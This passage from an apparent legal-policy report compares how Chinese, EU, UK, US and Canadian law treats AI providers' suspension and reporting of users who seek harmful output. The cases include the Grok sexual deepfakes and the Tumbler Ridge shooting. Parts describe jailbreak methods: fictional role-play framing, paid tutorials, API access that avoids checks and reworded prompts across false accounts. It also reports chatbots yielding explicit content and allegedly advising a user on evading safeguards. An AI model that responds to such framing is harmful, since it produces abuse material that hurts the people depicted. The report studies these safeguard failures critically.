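The developers' intent is easier to establish, because someone who only wants livelier conversation has no need to tell a model that it may ignore the law. The developers are therefore in a very different position from a provider whose safeguards fail against a skilled attacker.

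The appeal began at the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court on 14 January 2026. The court adjourned to consider whether authoritative experts should explain the technology, and held a second hearing on 21 May. On 3 December, the court convicted both developers of producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left their sentences unchanged. Beijing News' *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026) reports the outcome, citing the defendants' families, and Zhou confirmed it in Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

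The new wording ended a long disagreement over the charge. Prosecutors first charged the developers with disseminating obscene material. The trial court changed this to producing it, and accepted that private chats were not dissemination. The appeal court included both producing and disseminating in the conviction. Neither newspaper reported the court's reasons, so it is unclear whether it regarded a reply to a single user as dissemination or relied on something else, such as the public rankings. This matters to other providers because every chatbot replies to individual users.

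A second case supports holding developers responsible when they remove the safeguards themselves. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) described a service that Zheng, a former games-company programmer, built with five others. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and collected about $24,000. Examiners sampled 12,500 stills and found more than 9,000 of them obscene.

Zheng argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, replied that users did so within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over the output. It sentenced the six defendants to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed. The argument that the defendants caused the output is stronger here than in the Alien Chat case, because Zheng had set out to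 copy a foreign pornographic chatbot.

In both cases the developers had loosened the model's limits themselves, so neither judgment makes a provider criminally liable whenever a user defeats its safeguards. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, told the business news outlet Yicai that a company with a working filter must still update it regularly, and that it might be liable if it knew of a weakness, left it unfixed for a long time and so allowed large numbers of users to generate banned content. Records of repeated attempts could then count against a provider by helping to show that it knew of the weakness.

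Users can also be liable for what they do with the output. In March 2026, a Beijing court ordered a user to apologise and pay compensation for publishing defamatory AI-generated videos about a dead livestreaming host, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). Alien Chat's customers, by contrast, had kept their conversations private.

### Political speech

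The rules that require action against people seeking pornography also cover political speech. The standard's first group of risks includes inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, spreading "false and harmful information", and any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. A request for a satirical poem about national leaders might count as harming the national image, and a user who reworded the request after each refusal could reach the limit for suspension.

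The 2024 rule set a clear number of violations but was vague about what counted as one. The 2025 standard leaves both to the provider's judgement. A cautious provider has good reason to interpret political categories broadly, because displeasing a regulator can harm it more than displeasing a user.

Keyword lists add to the risk. The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the political group, which also covers violence and pornography. A banned slogan triggers a match whether a historian quotes it or an activist promotes it. A provider that counts every match as a violation could suspend the historian after a few questions.

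A provider cannot meet the standard by refusing every sensitive question, because the questions that a model must be willing to answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. However, the requirement to answer does not protect critical answers. TC260-003 told providers to check users' inputs in every conversation, so as to guide the model toward "positive" content.

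Under the standard, entering forbidden information can lead to a suspension, while Article 14 requires providers to report users for illegal activity. Chinese law treats some political expression as illegal, so a provider that is unsure may report the user to be safe. A mistake about political content can therefore lead to a report to the authorities as well as a lost account. China's rules and American companies both rely on counting violations, but a user in China can come to the state's attention for an opinion as well as for trying to build a weapon.

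### Enforcement and the grey market

Evidence that providers apply the suspension rule is weak. China Daily reported that a recent government campaign had removed more than 14,000 AI products and over 6 million pieces of illegal information, but these totals do not show how many users providers suspended, how many attempts came before a suspension or how many suspensions were mistakes. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, so even a very small error rate could affect many people.

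Yicai's *大模型被调成小黄文生成器，AI“聊黄”正滋生灰产* (2026), an investigation published in June, found people openly sharing and selling ways around chatbot safeguards. Social media users shared role-play instructions for DeepSeek and other chatbots, some with explicit sexual content, and popular posts had more than 10,000 likes. Sellers on shopping sites charged 6.9 to 48 yuan (about $1 to $7) for tutorials, and some had made more than 100 sales.

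DeepSeek refused the reporter's direct request for sexual material but complied when the reporter put the same request in a fictional setting. Its answers became more explicit as the reporter added instructions. The same approach worked on Qwen, Yuanbao, Gemini and Grok. The article says that accounts can be banned, but it describes no suspension in these tests. One reporter's experience is weak evidence about how providers enforce their limits, but better evidence that refusal training and filters were failing against a method people could buy for a few yuan.

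Enforcement had also pushed some of the trade into private chat groups, where popular posters moved their followers as platforms banned more accounts. In one group of 400 people, more than 67 per cent were born in 2000 or later. Some groups directed members to small apps inside WeChat that were connected to several companies' models and charged for use.

Many of the tutorials taught buyers to reach models through an API, which avoids some of the checks on the ordinary website. The Interim Measures also cover services offered through an API, but when a small app passes on its users' messages, the model's developer cannot apply a daily limit to each person unless the app identifies them.

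## European Union and United Kingdom rules, and the Grok dispute

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online services, also requires some companies to suspend repeat offenders. It applies to online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, which store what users post and show it to the public. Most chatbot conversations are private, so the article is a poor fit for users who repeatedly try to get harmful output from a chatbot. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act leaves a similar gap. Regulators in both places had to work around these gaps in January 2026, after people used Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children.

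### Suspensions under Article 23

According to the text in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, a platform must suspend, for a reasonable time and after a warning, users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content". The DSA's introductory recitals treat content as manifestly illegal if a layperson can see that it is illegal without substantive analysis. An image of child sexual abuse would qualify, but a disputed claim about a politician's finances would not.

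The platform has to judge each case individually and consider at least:

- how many manifestly illegal items the user provided in a given period
- what share they made up of everything the user provided in that period
- how serious the misuse was, including the type of content and its consequences
- what the user intended, if the platform can tell

Article 23 sets no number of violations that triggers a suspension. Considering the share of a user's posts that are illegal, as well as the total, protects heavy users, because three illegal posts among 10,000 are much weaker evidence of abuse than three among five. However, an abuser can lower that share by posting plenty of harmless material. A platform that automatically suspended everyone at the third flag would struggle to show that it had judged each case.

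Platforms must describe their policy in their terms, with examples of what they take into account and how they set the length of a suspension. China's 2025 standard provides for an announcement but not for these details. Article 23 also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspends someone over illegal content or a breach of its terms must give them a clear statement of reasons. The statement must describe the facts the service relied on, name the law or term that the user broke, disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to challenge the decision. Accusing the owner of the Samsung television of "cyber abuse" without further explanation would probably not meet these requirements.

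Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain free of charge to the company, which can't leave the decision entirely to software. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions are not binding. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 23.

### Whether a prompt "provides" content

These rules help a chatbot user only if the chatbot falls into the right legal category. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reported that all three had until the end of November to comply.

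In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say they argued for the search-engine label three years earlier, partly because ChatGPT was about to gain web access and the DSA's definition of a search engine covers any service that can, in principle, search the whole web. The designation subjects ChatGPT's search function to risk assessments, measures to reduce those risks, independent audits, data access for researchers and transparency reports. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

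Article 23 does not apply to search engines, so the designation does not oblige OpenAI to suspend anyone. OpenAI might still suspend users to reduce a risk it has identified. However, it is unclear how far the new duties extend beyond search, and a user trying to obtain malware may never trigger a web search.

Article 23's wording would make it hard to apply to chatbots even if they were platforms. The user provides a prompt, which is often legal, and the model writes the answer. In a private chat, only the user receives that answer. If the model refuses, nobody has produced any illegal content, so the platform would have nothing to count even after twenty failed attempts. China's 2024 rule avoided this problem by having providers count what users typed.

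Article 23 is better read as not covering private prompting, because it was written for material that users supply and platforms show to the public. One can reasonably argue that a user who orders an illegal image is as morally responsible for it as someone who uploads one, but applying the rule to private prompts would stretch it.

It is less clear who provides an image on X, where users could ask Grok for one in a public post and Grok's own account would publish the result. Somebody who reposts the image plainly provides it, but X's own system has arguably already done so. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that laws such as the DSA assume that users create content and platforms host it, and that Grok ended this division of labour by creating the content itself.

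The Commission has avoided deciding who "provided" each image by using other parts of the DSA. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission treats Grok as a function that X added to its platform, so it can ask whether X assessed the risks properly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reaches a similar view after studying the legal and technical links between Grok and X. She finds that Grok exists in three variants and is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its risk assessments.

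The same uncertainty affects users whom OpenAI bans for repeatedly seeking harmful output in private chats. They may not have the complaint rights in Article 20, which belong to users of online platforms. The right to reasons under Article 17 is more likely to apply, since ChatGPT stores conversations for its users much as a hosting service does, but the Commission's search-engine label does not settle whether it applies.

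### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation if they have equivalent capabilities. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

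A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI, the company behind Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with misuse. Meta declined to sign.

The chapter requires signatories to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. "Manipulation" here means an AI system manipulating people, rather than users manipulating a model. Signatories set their own limits for acceptable risk in advance, and should release a model only if every risk is below its limit.

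Large providers already use several of the safeguards the chapter suggests, including monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, so a developer can't judge a filter only by how it handles a single ordinary request. Developers must also continue monitoring after release.

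How soon a developer must send its initial report of a serious incident depends on the harm. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. A long series of failed jailbreak attempts would not count as a serious incident, even if the user's intentions were worrying.

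Neither the Act nor the chapter requires a developer to warn or suspend users. Bans could still matter for compliance if a developer argues that a model is safe to release because persistent attackers are banned before they succeed. The bans would then be part of the developer's safety case, and it should be able to show that they work. This reasoning applies only to systemic risks, so it would not cover most users who seek sexual images or help with a small fraud.

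### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and since 2 December the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with a narrow exception where national law gives someone a right to do so.

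The ban covers only some of the systems that can make such images. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make this material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, account for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about from reports.

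The amended Act comes closest to requiring action against persistent users in its duty to correct misuse. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. A provider could respond to detected abuse by repairing a filter, suspending the user or both. Suspensions alone would probably not satisfy the law, because suspending users after the system has made an image does not reliably prevent such images from being made.

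The amendment does little about individual users. It bans deployers from using a system to make this material, but the Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. Making a fake nude of a neighbour at home is therefore a matter for national criminal law.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission has not yet settled how reliable a safeguard must be, because its guidelines are a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

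Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the biggest "nudifier" sites, which exist to undress people in photographs, were still online on the first day of the EU's ban. Most of the biggest sites were accessible in at least two EU countries.

### When the UK Online Safety Act covers a chatbot

Whether the UK's Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot depends on its features. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explained this to companies in a November 2024 letter, available as DRCF's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024).

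| Feature of the chatbot | How the Act treats the service |
|---|---|
| Users can share its output with one another, talk to it as a group or publish chatbots of their own | User-to-user service, with duties to protect people from illegal content |
| It searches more than one website or database | Search service, with duties concerning what people find through it |
| It can generate pornographic images, video or audio | Must use highly effective age checks |
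| None of these | Outside the Act |

The Online Safety Act can cover a service without covering everything it produces. Ofcom (2026) explained in an update on 3 February that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally out of scope unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. For private pornographic images, the Act requires age checks but doesn't impose its duties on illegal content. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, although it could investigate X.

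The UK Online Safety Act's duties on user-to-user services concern content that other people may encounter. The company must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent people from seeing the most serious kinds, remove illegal content quickly and handle complaints. Blocking users is one possible step, but the Act has no equivalent of the rule on repeat offenders in Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act. X accepted a narrow duty of this kind in May, in a separate case about hate and terrorism. It promised to withhold UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it finds that a banned terrorist organisation runs them (Ofcom, 2026).

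The criminal law changed more than the Act did. It was already illegal to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been illegal to create such an image or request its creation. A user may therefore commit an offence by asking a chatbot for one, even if the chatbot refuses. This gives a British provider a much clearer reason than Article 23 would to treat repeated requests as misuse, but does not require it to suspend the user.

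The government also promised to look at how chatbots should be regulated, and Ofcom said in February that it was supporting that work. In October, Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that its strongest power, asking a court to disrupt a service, was not particularly fast. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to take urgent temporary action. Such a power would have been useful in January, when thousands of new images could appear while Ofcom waited for answers.

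### The Grok images

On 29 December 2025, xAI introduced a one-click feature that let users upload a photograph and ask Grok to change it. People quickly used it to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*.

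CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results to the 4.6 million that Grok had generated. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children implies about 100 in the sample, so chance alone could make the true total about a fifth higher or lower. Judging age and sexual content by eye adds further uncertainty, though even a total several times smaller would be a serious failure. Vergnolle describes the total as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the estimate doesn't support that description because a "sexualised" image may not meet the legal definition.

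X's safety team responded in early January by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 14 January, Elon Musk, who owns both companies, also placed responsibility on users, arguing that Grok acts only on their prompts and refuses illegal requests. He wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and said that when "adversarial hacking" gets an unexpected result, the company fixes the bug.

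Musk's denial covered only images of naked children, but the accusation was broader. Ofcom notes that British law prohibits possessing an image of a child that is intimate or depicts sexual activity, so an image can be illegal even if the child is not naked.

xAI nevertheless changed the tool. It restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on 14 January. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* describes the limits as measures to stop users from editing pictures into explicit images. X also blocked certain prompts in some countries, according to Just Security.

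Regulators acted faster than usual. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 15 January it welcomed X's changes but continued its investigation. On 26 January, the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it had sent the Commission a special risk report beforehand (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. French prosecutors, Ireland's regulator and California's attorney general also began inquiries.

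In February, Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its researchers would test the service directly, using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control. China's standard does not require its assessors to do this kind of direct testing.

Ofcom had not issued a decision by early December 2026. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrowed the case to illegal content and the related reporting and complaint duties. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without deciding whether X had breached its duties. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue,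 whichever is greater.

The Commission's case was also undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. By then, X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA without mentioning Grok as a risk in any of them. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

A final outcome could take years. The Commission investigated X for two years before issuing its first DSA fine, €120 million in a separate case about X's blue checkmarks. X has challenged the fine in court, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US government had applied to support the challenge.

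### Punishing users or changing the tool

X's position has some merit. A person who asks for a sexual image of a classmate has made a choice, and deserves punishment more than the many users who make harmless requests. Suspending that person doesn't affect anyone else's service. xAI can also point to large-scale enforcement, with 52,222 accounts suspended in 2026 by the time it sued a user in July for allegedly making child sexual abuse material.

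We can't tell from that number how many images each user had made before the suspension. The main weakness of X's position is timing, because the person in the picture has already been harmed by the time X closes the account. Grok could also publish its reply on X, where others could copy it before anyone reviewed it. Punishment might deter some of this, but users can open another account, and many will assume that nobody is watching.

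Suspension works much better when the tool already refuses most requests. In the earlier example of a three-flag ban, 1 per cent of attempts succeeded unnoticed, and the user had about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once before the ban. If half of all attempts succeed unnoticed and the provider flags the other half, that chance rises to 88 per cent, and the user gets three images on average. Article 23 requires a warning and frequent violations before suspension, so it allows still more images.

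In January, users did not need to try repeatedly to get harmful images from Grok. Just Security's central point is that Grok produced unlawful images in response to trivial prompts, so the feature itself made the harm predictable and easy to repeat. "Adversarial hacking" is a poor description of an ordinary request, and it is hard to reconcile with the CCDH estimate that about two-thirds of all the images Grok made were sexualised. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made a similar argument when the EU's ban took effect, saying that removing content after the harm was "not nearly enough".

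X may also have lacked the staff to rely on enforcement. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. A team that small could not have reviewed many accounts by hand, so it would also have had difficulty catching wrongful suspensions.

Changing the tool also restricts lawful users, but how much varies greatly with the change. Switching off image generation entirely would have stopped about 1.6 million images that were not sexualised, by CCDH's estimate. The paywall of 9 January was poorly targeted, because everyone who didn't pay lost the feature while abusers who paid kept it. Payment makes users easier to identify, though, which may deter some abusers.

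A block on generating undressed images of real people is much better targeted, because few people have a legitimate need for them. One exception is a surgeon who wants to show a patient the likely result of breast reconstruction. EU law would permit this with the patient's explicit consent, but a general chatbot has no good way to check that the person in a photograph has agreed. Most providers will probably refuse all such requests, so the surgeon would need a specialised service. Filters will also make mistakes with swimwear, medical photographs and family beach pictures.

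Limits that depend on the user's location protect victims poorly. Just Security notes that someone abroad can make an image of a person in Britain, and it can circulate in Britain within minutes. A user in Britain can also use a VPN to appear to be elsewhere. Just Security therefore recommends applying the limits worldwide. This is easy to defend for child sexual abuse material, which has practically no lawful use, but harder for satire or nudity, because a worldwide filter would apply the strictest country's rules to everyone.

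Just Security suggests that regulators might treat other capabilities as product defects, including code generation that can produce malware and models that give detailed instructions for dangerous substances. The argument is much weaker for these capabilities because removing them would harm many more lawful users, such as security staff and chemists, than banning fake nudes would. Vetted access and account-level monitoring therefore suit those fields better.

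xAI's first limits did not fully solve the problem either. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok had still produced sexualised images when users explicitly said that the people in them had not consented. Such a statement in the prompt should be one of the easiest signals for a filter to catch, and a provider that misses it has little excuse for blaming the user.

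Once a tool refuses simple requests, the remaining offenders are mostly people who work to get around its refusals, and X has a much stronger case for punishing them. The man xAI sued in July appears to be one of them. According to the complaint, he opened accounts under false identities and kept rewording his prompts after Grok refused him. xAI presents those refusals as proof that the fault was his, but they were also repeated warnings that xAI could have acted on if it had linked the accounts.

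## Reporting duties and account sanctions in the United States, Canada and India

US law requires providers to report some kinds of material and some serious incidents, but mostly lets them decide whether to suspend the user. A bill before Canada's parliament takes a similar approach. India's rules are closer to China's because they list suspension and termination among the measures a provider may have to take.

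| Rule | Trigger | Action on the account | Whom the provider must tell | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Knowledge of apparent material | None specified | A national clearing house | Fines of up to $1 million |
| US copyright law | Repeated infringement | Termination "in appropriate circumstances" | Users, about the policy | Loss of protection from damages |
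| California's and New York's frontier AI laws | A serious safety incident | None specified | State authorities | Civil penalties |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | A user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone | Interrupt the conversation and offer crisis help | Nobody directly, but guidelines would cover telling police | Penalties of up to C$20 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater |
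| India's IT Rules | Awareness of unlawful synthetic media | Prompt action, which may include suspension or termination | The authorities, where another law requires a report | Loss of protection from liability for users' content |

### Child sexual abuse material in the United States

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police. Once a provider has actual knowledge of the material, it must report it as soon as reasonably possible and preserve what it reported for a year. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

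Under the same section, providers do not have to monitor users or search for this material. One reason is that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a court might treat a company that searched on the government's orders as a government agent, which could make the evidence unusable. Many providers search voluntarily, but those that search less thoroughly will have less to report.

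If a chatbot refuses a series of requests, there may be no image to report. The same problem arises under Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act. An attempt can itself be a crime, but providers may choose whether to report a violation that seems only planned or imminent.

The law also lets providers decide most of what a report contains. When xAI sued a user in July, it cited 73,604 reports to NCMEC and at least 244 arrests in 2026, according to Deepfake Watch. A class action against xAI alleges that one of those reports was nearly useless. One plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abuse images from a photograph taken when she was eleven. According to the complaint, xAI sent NCMEC one report with only the original, innocent photograph, and did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and internet address data. No court has tested this allegation,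 but the number of reports does not show whether they contained enough information for investigators to identify an offender.

### Who is responsible for a prompted image

The plaintiffs in the two Grok cases before US courts blame different parties. xAI, which sued in federal court in Texas, calls the user's conduct a "calculated scheme to weaponize" its tool. The class-action plaintiffs blame the way xAI built Grok, and also name Stability AI, the developer of a downloadable image model, as a defendant.

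Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the main US law protecting websites from liability for what users post, may not protect xAI. It covers information that others provide, but not content that the company helped to create. Because Grok produces the image, xAI has a weaker claim to protection than a forum that hosts an upload. Courts have not yet settled how the law applies to generated content.

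Both sides could be partly right, because a user can be responsible for working around refusals and the company can also be liable for releasing a tool without adequate safeguards.

### Copyright and state AI laws

US copyright law has linked repeated violations to account sanctions since 1998. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an online service can avoid damages for its users' infringement if it meets several conditions, including adopting, announcing and reasonably implementing a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. Congress did not specify how many violations should lead to termination, and a service can choose not to have such a policy if it gives up the protection.

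A service can lose this protection by failing to carry out its own policy. Cox, an internet provider, had a thirteen-strike procedure, but it routinely restored customers it had terminated and later stopped terminating most repeat infringers. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy. A similar rule for chatbots could penalise a provider that publishes a strict limit but doesn't apply it. But a flag for sustained manipulation often depends on a guess about intent, whereas a copyright complaint usually identifies a specific work.

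State AI laws contain few rules about abusive users. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. Both laws concern dangers such as mass-casualty weapons and loss of control over a model, so one person's failed jailbreaks would not normally count as an incident.

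Both states also have companion chatbot laws that require protocols for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law lets people sue if a violation injures them. None of these four laws requires a provider to suspend a user for repeatedly seeking harmful output.

### The California stalking order

A court can order a suspension even if no statute requires one. In April 2026, a woman suing under the name Jane Doe asked a California court to make OpenAI cut off her former boyfriend's access to ChatGPT. Her lawyers' filing, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (Edelson PC, 2026), alleged that he had used the chatbot to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, sent them to her family, friends and colleagues, and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat.

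According to the filing, OpenAI had already deactivated his account once, in August 2025, after its systems flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. OpenAI rejected his appeal after what it described as a careful review, but reversed its decision the next day and apologised for the inconvenience. Doe reported him by name as her stalker that November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she saw no action. Police arrested him in January on four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, and he was later ordered released because of a procedural failure by the state.

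These are one side's allegations, but they point to a weakness in reviewing only the original flag. A reviewer could rightly decide that a user was not planning to build a weapon and still miss that they were harassing someone. Doe's complaint also contained information that no filter had, since she could identify the target of the reports and describe what happened outside ChatGPT. Linking her complaint to the earlier flag would have given OpenAI a good reason to review the whole account again.

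On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe's lawyers say the company agreed to a suspension on 9 April, after they told it they were going to court. In both versions, OpenAI had accepted the suspension before the judge extended it.

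OpenAI argued that the order could violate the user's freedom of speech. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. The law professor Eugene Volokh agreed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that the order raised serious concerns. OpenAI may ban the man on its own initiative, but a judge's order is government action. The man was not a party to the case, so he could not defend his own rights.

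Volokh accepted that an emergency order might be justified, especially if another court had found that the person had committed a crime and was seriously unwell. The procedural objection is persuasive against a long ban, because the judge should hear from the person who will lose access, but it is weaker against a three-week suspension in response to alleged death threats, since the harm to Doe could have been irreversible.

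The filing argued that suspending the account would not burden OpenAI, but this ignores the user's interests. It also cited a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as evidence of violent plans. Volokh thought the title probably referred to the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy. If so, a reviewer who relied on the title would have mistaken a medical delusion for a plan to kill.

Another lawsuit concerns whether a provider must warn potential victims. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according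 to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If liability depends on what a provider knew, monitoring accounts could increase its legal risk by creating a record of warning signs. Any legal duty to respond sensibly to serious flags should therefore avoid rewarding companies that choose not to monitor accounts.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

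She had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026), and decided against it. A spokesperson said the activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", The Decoder reported.

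O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what they could see at the time. According to the letter, OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who opened new accounts, but it missed the attacker's second account. The company discovered that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

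OpenAI banned the first account for violent content, and the case is not an established example of jailbreaking. However, Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a September report in Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on getting around its safeguards. If the report is accurate, she may have evaded some safeguards, but it doesn't establish that she tried repeatedly. The conversations may provide an answer, and a California judge has ordered their release in lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the provincial government, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

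In her letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting police more flexible. OpenAI might now refer a user to police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

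OpenAI had started revising its criteria months before the letter, but it did not answer Global News's question about when the changes took effect. If the new criteria were in force before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. Solomon later asked for a review of this kind. According to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026), he wanted the company to reassess whether each message it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

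OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### Canada's proposed law

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to supervise large social networks and chatbots. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, which was due to consider amendments in the new year.

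Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. The same duty covers suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Providers must also take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot will give users harmful content, such as content that incites violence.

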